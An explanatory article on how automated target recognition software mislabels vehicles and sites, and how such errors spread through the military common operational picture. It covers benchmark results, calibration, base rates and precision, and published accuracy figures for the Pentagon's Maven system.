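# Misclassification by automated target recognition and its effect on the common operational picture

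## Target recognition, the shared picture and what a target label means

Automated target recognition (ATR) is software that finds objects in sensor data and assigns them to classes such as "tank" or "truck". The data may come from a radar, a drone's video camera, an infrared camera or a satellite. A common operational picture (COP) is a single display, shared by more than one command, of the position and status of friendly, enemy, neutral and civilian elements. Armed forces now feed ATR labels into the COP, along with intelligence reports and database records, and commanders use the resulting symbols to choose what to attack. Misclassification means labelling an object, person or site with the wrong type, side or legal status.

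Both ATR and the COP developed from methods older than machine learning. Radar operators in the Second World War recognised aircraft by ear. A radar signal that bounces off a moving object returns at a slightly different frequency (the Doppler effect). Operators played the returning signal as sound, and a trained listener could judge the size of the object, the type of vehicle and sometimes whether it was an animal. But the listener had to learn a separate sound for every kind of target, fast targets could be inaudible, and mistakes were common. Engineers later automated the comparison by storing recorded echoes from known objects in a library and writing software that picked the entry most like a new echo. Vibrating and spinning parts add their own patterns to the echo, which such software could use to tell wheeled from tracked vehicles. Many newer recognisers are neural networks, programs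 that learn to classify from large numbers of labelled examples.

The shared picture began as a map on a headquarters wall. Staff officers drew symbols for friendly and enemy units on overlays and changed them by hand as reports came in, so two headquarters could have different pictures of the same area. On an electronic common operational picture, everyone from the senior commander to a pilot can see the same symbols, right or wrong, at nearly the same time.

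### From sensor to strike

The route from a sensor to a strike varies between forces, but its usual stages are these:

1. A sensor records an image, a radar echo or a radio signal.
2. The recogniser marks an object in the data and gives it a class, usually with a confidence score.
3. Software or an analyst attaches the detection to a track, which is a stored record of one moving object with its number, position, motion and identity label, or to a database record of a fixed site. Combining reports from several sources into one estimate is data fusion.
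4. The COP displays the track or record as a symbol.
5. A command nominates the object, which means proposing it for a target list.
6. Intelligence staff vet the nomination by checking whether the information behind it is accurate. In US practice a further check, validation, asks whether the target still fits the commander's objectives and the rules.
7. Military lawyers advise on the law of war and on the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may shoot.
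8. A commander with the necessary authority approves the target.
9. A unit carries out the strike, and analysts assess the result.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine on joint targeting, describes a targeting cycle whose steps may overlap rather than follow a strict order. Under the doctrine, planned action against "sensitive" targets, such as those with a high probability of collateral damage, warrants review and approval by the President or the Secretary of Defense.

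A false label can enter at several of these points. The recogniser may mistake a bus for a missile carrier. A database record may be out of date, or a fusion step may join reports of two different objects, even when the recogniser is right or plays no part. For some strikes, the public evidence does not show where the error arose. People often blame "the AI" in all these cases, but the remedies differ, since better training images will not correct an old database entry.

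### Deliberate and dynamic targets

The time available for the checks depends on how the target was found. Planners choose a deliberate target early enough to include it in a plan or in the air tasking order, which sets out a day's air missions. They work from files, and the US standards for target development, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01*, cover the structure and content of electronic target folders and have a separate part on vetting, validation and target lists.

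*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) gives an hour-by-hour timetable of this planning for aircraft, which takes 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of the day's missions. Target development and nomination run from about 60 to 36 hours before execution. Matching targets to weapons and aircraft overlaps with this stage and continues until 18 hours before execution. In recent practice, staffs have done most of the work on the target list in spreadsheets and slides, which are hard to keep consistent between commands. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco count the resulting version errors among the risks of civilian harm and friendly fire. Such errors can occur without a recogniser. The information used in the planning can also be out of date, since the file on a building may be years older than the plan to strike it. Accounts of the strike on a school at Minab, in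 Iran, include an outdated target record.

A dynamic target is one that a force identifies too late to include in the plan. An earlier edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* divides such targets into "unplanned" ones, which the force knew of but had not scheduled, and "unanticipated" ones, which it did not expect. Allies have adopted the vocabulary. The Australian Defence Force's *ADDP 3.14 Targeting* (2022), for example, replaced "planned" and "immediate" with "deliberate" and "dynamic". Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that only a few aircraft wait on alert for dynamic targets, so a force can handle only a small number this way.

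The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* says it is a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with buildings and dynamic targeting with vehicles, because planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets too. The two differ in when a force must reach positive identification, the degree of certainty that rules of engagement require before it attacks something as a military target. In a reservation to NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), the alliance's targeting doctrine, Italy insisted that for dynamic targets this identification belongs to the execution phase, at the "fix" step, when the force pins down what it has just found. Reviewers have more time to assess a deliberate target, but they may be relying on a file that nobody has checked against what is on the ground. Information about a dynamic target is fresh, but reviewers may have only minutes to assess it.

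### What the thing is, whose it is and whether anyone may attack it

The Joint Chiefs of Staff define a target as an entity or object "that performs a function for the adversary" and that a force is considering for engagement or other action. A truck therefore becomes a target because of what it does and for whom, rather than because of the kind of object it is. The same doctrine separates physical characteristics, such as shape, size, heat and radar reflection, from functional ones, such as what the object is used for and how active it is. Sensors detect the physical characteristics, but according to the U.S. Air Force the functional ones "most often cannot be directly observed", so analysts must infer them, sometimes with a good deal of speculation.

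A single label on a screen can indicate what an object is (a truck), whose it is (the enemy's), and whether a force may lawfully attack it.

In a hypothetical case, a drone films a farmer's white pickup on a country road, and the recogniser correctly labels it "pickup truck" with 95 percent confidence. An hour earlier, an informant had reported an armed group driving a different white pickup away from a weapons store nearby. An analyst, or a fusion program, wrongly joins that report to the drone's detection as a single track. The track now has the identity "hostile", and its symbol on the COP changes colour. The track shows the right type of vehicle but the wrong side, and the legal conclusion drawn from it is also wrong, because neither the farmer nor his truck is a lawful target.

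If the details of the story were different, the error would be in a different place. If the software had mistaken irrigation pipes in the back of the truck for rocket tubes, the error would have been in the recogniser's output. The same mistake about side would have led to friendly fire if the truck had carried allied soldiers out of uniform. If the truck had been the armed group's ambulance, the type and side would have been right but the legal status wrong. Investigators who had only the final symbol, with no log of the detections and reports behind it, could not tell which of these errors had occurred.

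The Joint Chiefs of Staff list "identifiable time" among the characteristics of a target, meaning the period in which something is recognisable as a threat before it blends in with the objects around it. A pickup with a launcher on the back is easy to single out until the crew takes the launcher off. After that it looks like any other pickup on camera, and the hostile label depends on the track alone. If the track has jumped to a different vehicle at a junction, the picture shows no obvious sign of the switch.

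Legal status is the hardest of the three to reduce to a symbol. Many forces keep a no-strike list of protected entities such as hospitals, but the list does not show exactly what the law forbids. Germany noted in its reservation to the NATO doctrine that an entity may be listed for policy reasons alone, so attacking a listed entity does not always break the law. More importantly for civilians, a building's absence from the list does not make it a lawful target, and someone still has to apply the legal tests to it.

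### False positives, precision, base rates and calibration

A false positive occurs when the system labels something as a target that isn't one, like the farmer's pickup. A false negative occurs when the system misses a real target or labels it as something else, such as recording a rocket launcher as a delivery lorry. False positives endanger civilians and friendly troops, while false negatives leave enemy weapons free to fire. Lowering the threshold for labelling something a target usually reduces false negatives but adds false positives.

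Precision is the share of all "target" labels that are correct. It depends on the quality of the recogniser and also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of real targets among everything the system looks at. Suppose a recogniser scans 10,000 vehicles in a day, of which 100 are military. It correctly labels 90 of the military vehicles as targets and wrongly labels 1 percent of the 9,900 civilian vehicles, or 99. The operator receives 189 "target" labels, and fewer than half are correct. On a front line where half of the 10,000 vehicles are military, the same recogniser produces 4,500 correct labels and 50 wrong ones, a precision of about 99 percent. A precision figure from a test range full of tanks is therefore a poor guide to the system's precision over a city.

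Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a system is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the labels it gives 90 percent confidence are correct. An overconfident system may show the same 90 percent for labels that are right only six times in ten, and the operator cannot see the difference on the screen.

These measures mean little unless the reader knows what the tester was scoring. Labelling the farmer's vehicle a pickup counts as a success if the tester is scoring vehicle types, but as a false positive if the tester treats the label as a judgement about lawful targets. The 95 percent in the example applied to the label "pickup". A hurried reader can easily apply it to "hostile" as well, although the recogniser gave no estimate for that.

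### Maven Smart System

US commanders now see such labels most often in Maven Smart System, the military's targeting and command software, which the data company Palantir builds. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by labelling drone imagery. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses "Maven" for the wider programme, which includes ATR, and "Maven Smart System" for the platform on which people work, which receives ATR as one of its feeds. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, so a false symbol on a Maven screen does not prove that a recogniser failed.

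Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around potential targets in satellite or drone imagery, and analysts are responsible for reviewing and validating the labels. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026). A user can select a detection, compare the aircraft or guns within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result without leaving the program. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are a newer addition. A former Maven technology chief cited by CSIS said they can take in thousands of detections and find patterns across time. Any wrong labels among those detections would become part of the patterns.

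Software of this kind is a decision support system. It gathers, ranks or recommends, while a person keeps the formal decision. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, treat it separately from autonomous weapons because, they argue, a criticism of one type of system may not hold for another. Palantir likewise maintains that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report that Newsmax ran as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Palantir's position identifies who is responsible, but not how closely those people examine each label.

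The case for Maven rests mostly on speed. In exercises, about 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps matched the output of the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Both figures measure throughput, not the share of targets that were correctly identified.

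Use of Maven has spread quickly. The May 2024 contract provided for thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function, according to Albon's *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024). By March 2026 every combatant command had the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). A senior Pentagon official quoted by Harper said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. User counts should be treated with some caution, since Palantir's technology chief told Congress in 2024 that Maven had "tens of thousands" of users, while the director of the agency then running much of the programme gave a figure of 20,000 active users in 2025. Many of the newer users may never work on targeting, because the platform now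 also handles logistics and routine reporting.

In March 2026 the Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered that Maven become a program of record, with its own stable funding, by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. Harper reported the order eight days before that deadline, but did not report that it had been completed. Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Marine Corps has since opened the system to personnel at every echelon in all its commands, including the reserves, under an agreement of 1 October. Until then only selected Marine units had licences, and they could use them only on the military's secret-level network. About 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before an August training summit.

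## How recognition software labels an object, and why the label can be wrong

Recognition software reduces a large image to a few labelled objects and discards most of the data. Armed forces publish little about the software they use in the field, so much of what outsiders know about its errors comes from academic tests. Many of these tests use synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture of the ground by combining the echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects as it moves.

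### From an image to a label

The classic radar design is a three-stage system that Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, proposed in 1993. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the stages as pre-screening, discrimination and classification.

Pre-screening is the detection step. A common method compares each pixel with the average brightness of the pixels around it and flags it if it is brighter by a set margin. Because the threshold depends on the surrounding terrain, bright rocky ground does not set off alarms everywhere. Engineers call this a constant false alarm rate detector because they choose the acceptable rate of false alarms in advance. Even at one false alarm per million pixels, an image of 100 million pixels yields about 100 false alarms, whether or not it contains a vehicle.

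Discrimination examines each flagged region more closely and rejects clutter, the radar term for echoes from trees, rocks and other things that are not targets. If this step or the earlier one that flags regions discards a real vehicle, the classifier cannot correct the false negative. A boulder or shed that gets through both steps goes to a classifier that may have labels only for vehicles.

Feature extraction then describes the object as a compact set of numbers. In older systems, engineers designed these features by hand. One approach treats a vehicle's echo as the sum of the echoes from a few bright points, such as corners and flat plates. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, list the numbers that describe each point, including its strength, position, length and orientation. Two of the numbers help identify the shape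 of the part, because a cylinder, a straight edge and a three-sided corner each reflect radar differently. The software compares the pattern of points with stored patterns from known vehicles. A neural network instead learns its own features by adjusting its internal weights until it labels the training images correctly. This training does not direct it to use the vehicle rather than the ground beside it.

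The last layer of the network produces one score for each class in its training set. A function called softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to 100 percent. If there are K classes with scores z₁ to z_K, the share for class i is:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

Here exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. The software picks the class with the largest share and compares that share with a threshold. If the share is above the threshold, it outputs the class, the location and usually the percentage. If not, it may drop the detection or pass it to an analyst as uncertain.

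### How softmax gives a confident answer for an unknown object

Suppose a network can assign only three labels: rocket launcher, tank and army truck. A real launcher comes into view, and the network gives it scores of 9, 5 and 4 for those labels. Softmax turns these scores into 97.6 percent for launcher, 1.8 percent for tank and 0.7 percent for truck.

A crop sprayer with long folded pipes then drives past. It does not look much like anything in the training set, so all three scores are low: 1, −3 and −4. The percentages are still the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. Here exp(1), exp(−3) and exp(−4) are 2.718, 0.050 and 0.018, and 2.718 divided by their total is again 0.976.

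The 97.6 percent therefore means only "launcher rather than tank or truck", since the network has no score for anything else on the road. An operator cannot separate the sprayer from the launcher by setting a threshold on this percentage, however high.

The threshold catches an unknown object if its scores happen to lie close together, because its highest probability is then low. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes setting a threshold as a common way to deal with unknown objects, on the assumption that they will get low probabilities.

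In *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, Lee and Kim (2024) checked that assumption on radar images of ten vehicles. They trained a network on five and showed it all ten. The top percentage separated familiar vehicles from unfamiliar ones fairly well. When they swapped the two groups, training on the five that had been unfamiliar, the separation became much worse, although the best threshold hardly moved. Trying only the first arrangement would have given a developer understandable but misplaced confidence in the threshold.

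### Radar, infrared and daylight video

The sensor determines which mistakes are likely. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf compare the main types of sensor, and the table lists the points that matter most for recognition.

| | Radar image | Infrared | Daylight video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works at night | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lighting changes the object's appearance | No | No | Yes |
| Needs stored views from many angles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
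| Can reveal the sensor's position | Yes, because it transmits | No | No |
| Equipment size and cost | Higher | Lower | Lower |

Daylight video is the easiest of the three for a person to check, and the only one that reliably shows colour and markings, such as a red cross on an ambulance. Shadows, glare, smoke and cloud degrade it. An infrared camera records heat, so a truck stands out while its engine is running but may blend into the ground once it has cooled. Fog and rain also weaken the infrared image.

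Radar works through cloud and darkness, but its images differ from photographs. Echoes from many small surfaces add together or cancel out, which gives the image a grainy pattern called speckle. The top of a tall object can appear closer to the radar than its base, so a tree or building may overlap a vehicle beside it. Echoes can also bounce off several surfaces before they return, which puts bright spots where there is no object. Zhou and colleagues note that even a small change in viewing angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly. Two images of the same vehicle may then differ more than images of two different vehicles. The people who label training images face the same difficulty, and some of their labels are wrong.

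### The MSTAR benchmark

For about three decades, researchers have tested radar recognition software on MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a public set of radar images that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, produced in the 1990s. The usual version has ten vehicles: two tanks, four other armoured vehicles, a self-propelled howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. Each image is 128 pixels square, has a resolution of about one foot and shows a single vehicle in the middle.

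Under "standard operating conditions", a network trains on radar images taken at 17 degrees below the horizontal (the depression angle) and is tested on images taken at 15 degrees. Both sets show the same vehicles, mostly on the same grass field. Networks now score about 99 percent. The test has no "none of these" class, so it cannot show how a network would label an object outside its training classes, such as a school bus.

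Under "extended operating conditions," the test images differ from the training images in some way. They may be taken from 30 or 45 degrees, show a different version of the same tank, or contain added noise or artificial obstructions. Scores usually fall, by an amount that depends on the test. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf counted more than 33 kinds of extended trial in the literature. Public data are limited here too, since their table has images at 30 and 45 degrees for only three of the ten vehicles. In one experiment with MSTAR, researchers replaced the ground around the vehicles in the test images, and accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 percent.

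Despite these limits, more than half of studies on radar target recognition still rely on MSTAR, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025). *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) uses the same images to build a system that can answer an analyst's questions about them.

### A harder test on a larger dataset

Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. The new dataset covers 40 types of civilian vehicle, including cars, buses and trucks, in five settings: city, factory, woodland, bare soil and a sandstone area. A drone flying at 120 to 400 metres recorded the vehicles at four depression angles and in two radar bands. The published total of 194,324 images counts every picture twice, once in each of two coordinate systems, so there are about 97,000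 separate pictures.

The table shows the best score any method in the benchmark reached under each condition. Classification accuracy is the share of vehicles the method classified correctly, and guessing would score 2.5 percent. The detection score, mean average precision, also depends on whether the method found the vehicle and put the box in the right place.

| Difference between training and test images | Best classification accuracy (%) | Best detection score (%) |
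|---|---|---|
| None (random split of the same collection) | 96.4 | 95.5 |
| Simple scenes to cluttered scenes | 33.6 | 37.2 |
| Depression angle of 15° to steeper angles | 43.1 | 33.5 |
| One side of the vehicle to its other sides | 29.0 | 28.7 |
| One radar band to another | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| One polarisation (orientation of the radar wave) to others | 84.6 | 75.3 |

No single method had the best classification score in every test. The method that scored highest under standard conditions, at 96.4 percent, scored only 19.5 percent in the cluttered scenes. The method that scored lowest under standard conditions, at 76.4 percent, scored highest when the test showed other sides of the vehicle. A buyer who chose a recogniser by its standard score could easily pick the wrong one for the conditions where it will be used.

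These figures are not rates of civilian harm. The main dataset contains no military vehicles, and the test counts confusing two similar cars as an error, just as it counts confusing a bus with a lorry. Liu and colleagues combined their 40 civilian types with the ten MSTAR vehicles in one test, and the best method labelled 85.2 percent correctly. That figure is overall accuracy, which does not show how often a civilian vehicle received a military label. Different radars also recorded the two sets in different places, so a network could have separated military from civilian vehicles using cues unrelated to the vehicles themselves.

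### Reliance on the background

A network will use anything in the picture that helps it get the training labels right. If all the images of one tank come from the same patch of grass, the grass predicts the label as well as the tank does. Researchers had shown by 2004 that recognisers could use the MSTAR backgrounds in this way.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured the effect with a modern network, averaging each result over three training runs. The network scored 99.1 percent on full MSTAR images. Shaya then blanked out the centre of every image, leaving only a thin frame of ground with no vehicle, and retrained the network. It still labelled 73.3 percent of the images correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. ATRNet-STAR has the same weakness: accuracy on its standard test was 63.3 percent for images that contain no vehicle.

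This shows that a network can identify a vehicle from the background, but not that a network trained on full images relies on the background, because the vehicle alone was also enough for 98.5 percent accuracy on MSTAR. An earlier study that Shaya cites provides evidence of such reliance. When researchers removed the background from the test images, the accuracy of a network trained on full images dropped from 98 to 33 percent.

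Shaya's network did much worse when the scene changed, scoring 96.8 percent in the two simple settings where it had trained and 22.8 percent in the three new ones. A version that saw only the vehicle and a small area around it scored 30.8 percent in the new settings, so the background had caused some of the errors. But cropping recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost, so most of the loss must have other causes, such as trees and buildings that hide part of the vehicle or add echoes of their own. More radar training did not solve the problem either. SARATR-X, a model first trained on about 180,000 radar images, did better than the ordinary network on pictures without a vehicle but worse in the new scenes.

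Wijeratne, Zhang and colleagues (2024), from the University of Southern California and the US Army Research Laboratory, examined in *PAHD* which parts of an image influenced individual decisions. They built a graph neural network, which treats each pixel as a point linked to its eight neighbours and passes information along the links. It reached 99.20 percent accuracy on MSTAR under the usual setup, close to the best published results, though one of the paper's two comparison tables lists a rival at 99.30 percent.

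Their software highlights the pixels that most influenced the network's label. These were mostly on the vehicle and its radar shadow when the network was right, but tended to be in the background when it was wrong. The paper illustrates the second pattern with two images and gives no count of how many errors fitted it. One image showed a BTR-70 troop carrier that the network labelled as a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, with 46 percent for the wrong label and 39 percent for the right one. The other showed a T-72 tank that it labelled as a BRDM-2 scout car, with 27 percent for the wrong label and 25 percent for the right one.

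Wijeratne and colleagues advise commanders not to depend on the classifier alone when it misclassifies an object, but a commander does not know when that has happened. The highlighted pixels could help, since an officer who saw them scattered over an empty field would have a reason to doubt the label.

### Changes of angle, terrain, weather and sensor

The angle of view also changes between a test range and an operation, and for radar it may matter even more than the background. Shaya trained networks with the same number of images each time and varied the depression angles. Average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39 percent at 30 degrees, and 26 percent at 45. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help, and sometimes hurt, because it left fewer images at the angle closest to the test. Shaya did not try adding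 more data at every angle, which might give a better result.

The radar's viewing direction has a similar effect. In the test by Liu and colleagues, the networks trained on views from one 60-degree sector around each vehicle and had to recognise it from all other angles. The best score was 47 percent in one neighbouring sector and as low as 20 percent in another. The better sector is the mirror image of the training views, and most vehicles look much the same from left and right, which probably explains the difference.

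Terrain changes the background around a vehicle and how much of the vehicle the sensor can see. Most of the classifiers did worst in woodland, where several scored below 7 percent. A classifier trained on data from open ground may therefore do worst where vehicles are most likely to be hidden.

The public radar tests provide less evidence about the effects of weather. Liu and colleagues made most of their recordings at night, in light wind and with no rain or snow. Radar works through cloud, but wet soil, snow and mud still change the echoes from the ground and the vehicle. A score from dry conditions does not measure that effect.

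Changing the sensor reduced accuracy less in the same benchmark. The best method was still 89.2 percent accurate when the test images came from a different radar band. But the drone and the resolution were the same, so this result is little evidence of how well a recogniser would work if moved from a drone to a satellite.

A vehicle's appearance also changes when its crew turns the turret, opens the hatches or loads equipment on the roof. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) argues that training sets should cover all these variations, along with objects that software could confuse with the targets. Collecting so many real images would be very expensive, so the paper proposes generating them with two different simulators. But every simulator simplifies the physics, and a network trained on its images may learn those simplifications.

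### Missing classes and look-alikes

A training set can never include every object in a war zone, yet most recognisers choose from a closed list of classes. Safaei, VS and colleagues, a team that included the US Army Research Laboratory, wrote in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (2022) that existing ATR algorithms were not robust to classes they had not seen in training. The alternative is open-set recognition, which *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) defines as sorting objects into K known classes and putting everything else into one extra class, K + 1. This is difficult because the developer has no examples of the extra class, or only a few that may not resemble what turns up later.

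Partial gaps in the training data also cause errors. Shaya simulated a reference library in which 30 vehicle types had images at the test angle and the other 10 had images only at a different angle. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, accuracy on those 10 types was 9.0 percent, compared with 22.4 percent when no type had images at the test angle. Adding test-angle images for most types therefore lowered accuracy on the rest. The network labeled 89.5 percent of the images of those 10 types as one of the 30 better-covered types. Shaya attributes this to the network having learned to associate the appearance of the test angle with those 30 types.

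An operator would find this hard to notice, because the network got 69 percent of the other 30 types right at the same angle. Shaya describes the mistakes as confident, although the experiment counted which names the network chose and did not report its confidence percentages. The network had also been trained on these vehicles from another angle. Since the software normally has the viewing angle, it could at least refer an object to an analyst when the library has no view of a likely match from a similar angle.

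Several methods are designed to detect unknown objects from the network's internal features rather than its final percentages. Lee and Kim tested some of them on MSTAR with a reduced training set, varying which vehicles were unknown. They measured AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random unknown object as stranger than a random known one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. OpenMax, which estimates how far an object lies from the centre of each known class, scored between 0.62 and 0.88. Another distance method scored between 0.45 and 0.92. Lee and Kim's modification raised OpenMax's scores, but they still varied widely, from 0.65 to 0.91.

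A filter that rejects unknown objects well can also mishandle many known ones. In its worst case, OpenMax correctly rejected 85 percent of the unknown vehicles but handled only 21 percent of the known ones correctly. Operators who lost that many real targets would be tempted to turn the filter off.

Look-alikes are even harder to reject. A civilian version of a military truck may differ from it by only a few fittings, whereas a crop sprayer may have some features that no launcher has. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) reports a test on ordinary photographs of aircraft in which the unknown types closely resembled the known ones. A softmax threshold low enough to accept 95 percent of the known aircraft also accepted 64 percent of the unknown ones. A new training method reduced this to 53 percent. In a separate test on cars, where the unknown pictures mostly showed quite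 different things, the softmax threshold accepted only about 18 percent of them. Testing rejection with obviously foreign objects can therefore make a recogniser look much safer than it is.

In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) present a method that addresses this problem. It checks whether the object has enough in common with known examples of the class that the network proposes, in addition to checking whether the score is high. They report that the method substantially reduced confident false acceptances on sets of photographs that included birds and aircraft. The gain may not be the same for radar or infrared images, which contain less detail and more noise.

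### Poor calibration

A network can also be overconfident about classes it was trained on, partly because of how it learns. In ordinary training, the penalty for each image is −ln(p), where p is the share the network gives to the correct class. The penalty is 0.105 when p is 90 percent and 0.010 when p is 99 percent. The network can therefore keep reducing its penalty by raising p long after it classifies every training image correctly. With a small training set, this easily leads to percentages near 100 that overstate the network's accuracy on new images.

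Lee and Kim used a common remedy called label smoothing. With their settings and five classes, the training target was 68 percent for the correct class and 8 percent for each of the others, instead of 100 and zero. This discourages extreme percentages, but it does not guarantee good calibration.

Calibration also depends on the scenes in which the developer checked it. Shaya's network was right 96.8 percent of the time in familiar scenes, so an average confidence of about 97 percent would have been well calibrated there. In the new scenes it was right 22.8 percent of the time, and its confidence scores would have been badly misleading unless they fell as far as its accuracy did.

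The three sample images in the graph-network study show how hard it can be to choose a safe confidence threshold. The network assigned 53 percent confidence to its correct label and 46 and 27 percent to its two wrong ones, and Wijeratne and colleagues still described the 46 percent confidence as high. A threshold of 50 percent would have kept the correct label and rejected both errors, but three images are far too few to justify that setting. A developer would need many examples from the area of operations to choose a threshold properly.

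### Decoys and camouflage

All the causes so far can produce errors without anyone trying to deceive the software, but in war the other side also uses decoys, which imitate the physical characteristics of a target. A recogniser that labels an inflatable launcher as a launcher has matched the appearance correctly, but it has no information about whether the object can fire. This false positive wastes a weapon and endangers any civilians who live near the decoy.

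Camouflage instead hides those characteristics or makes the object look like its surroundings. Zhou and colleagues note that the early Lincoln Laboratory work already reported detection rates separately for camouflaged and uncamouflaged targets. Among the unsolved problems, they also list deliberate interference, including jamming and small, calculated changes to an image that make a neural network mislabel it.

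A Ukrainian developer has said that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because of camouflage. This is one person's estimate, and it covers only missed targets, not how often the software marks civilian vehicles. But if a unit lowers the detection threshold to find the missed vehicles, the software will also mark more tractors and vans.

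## How often the labels are wrong in tests and in operations

Where civilian traffic is heavy, nearly all the false labels that a lower threshold adds fall on civilian vehicles. The commander needs to know how likely a given "target" label is to be correct, but published figures on military recognisers seldom show this. Most are single accuracy percentages, which can be very high even when most of the target labels are wrong.

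### The formula for precision

Precision depends on the base rate, b, and on two properties of the recogniser. Sensitivity, s, is the share of real targets that it labels as targets. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of everything else that it labels as targets. The formula is:

precision = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass under a drone in a day and 100 of them are rocket launchers, so the base rate is 1 percent. A recogniser with 90 percent sensitivity labels 90 of the launchers correctly and misses 10. If its false-positive rate is 5 percent, it also labels 495 of the 9,900 other vehicles as launchers. The operator gets 585 launcher labels, of which 90 are correct, so precision is about 15 percent. If engineers cut the false-positive rate to 0.5 percent, the false labels fall to about 50 and precision rises to about 65 percent.

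The same relation is easier to reason about as odds. Before the recogniser labels a vehicle, the odds that it is a launcher are 1 to 99. A "launcher" label multiplies those odds by s/f, which is 18 in the first case, so they become 18 to 99. The engineers control s/f, but the initial odds depend on where the drone flies. To reach 95 percent precision on this road, s/f would have to be about 1,900, so a recogniser with 90 percent sensitivity could mislabel only about one civilian vehicle in 2,100.

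Even 95 percent precision produces many errors at the pace of recent campaigns. According to CSIS, the United States used Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what was possible before the system existed. At 95 percent precision, a list of 1,000 targets would contain 50 false ones unless a reviewer caught them. This is an illustration, not an estimate for that war, because many of its targets may have come from files rather than from a recogniser.

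The base rate also changes as a war goes on. If the force in the example destroys 80 of the 100 launchers and civilian traffic stays the same, the recogniser finds 18 of the remaining 20 and still produces 495 false labels. Its precision drops from 15 to 3.5 percent, although the software has not changed. Operators who learned in the first week how far to trust it would trust it too much by the fourth week.

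### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Accuracy is the share of all objects that the software labels correctly. In the first case above, the recogniser correctly labels 90 launchers and 9,405 other vehicles, so its accuracy is 95 percent. A program that labelled every vehicle civilian would score 99 percent without finding any launchers. Cutting the recogniser's false-positive rate to 0.5 percent raises its precision from 15 to 65 percent, but its accuracy rises only to 99.4 percent, barely above that of the program that finds no launchers.

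Officials and journalists also use "accuracy" for other quantities. If a recogniser's "60 percent accuracy" means sensitivity, it misses 40 of the 100 launchers, and the figure doesn't measure how often it mislabels civilian vehicles. If it means precision, four in ten launcher labels are false. If it means the share of all vehicles labelled correctly, the recogniser is wrong about 4,000 of the 10,000, which would make it close to worthless. A commander who hears only the percentage cannot tell which is meant.

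Accuracy also depends on the threshold, which the user can adjust. The table gives invented but plausible figures for one recogniser at three threshold settings, applied to the same 10,000 vehicles.

| Threshold | Launchers found | Launchers missed | False labels | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 2 | 1,485 | 6% |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| High | 60 | 40 | 50 | 55% |

Raising the threshold from low to high removes more than 1,400 false labels but misses 38 more launchers. Troops under rocket fire may reasonably want the low setting, provided that somebody checks the results. If each check takes two minutes, the low setting requires about 53 hours of checking a day and the high setting less than four. A unit with too few analysts for the low setting will either leave some labels unchecked or check them faster. Improving all three rows would require better software.

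### Published figures for Maven

The most quoted figures for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to Military Times' account of the report, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility.

Accounts differ on where the lowest figure applies. The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) attributes the figure to US officials and links it to Maven's difficulty adapting to different terrain. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm from military action, links it to desert such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape suddenly. Airwars also lists snow, dense foliage and decoys as known problems.

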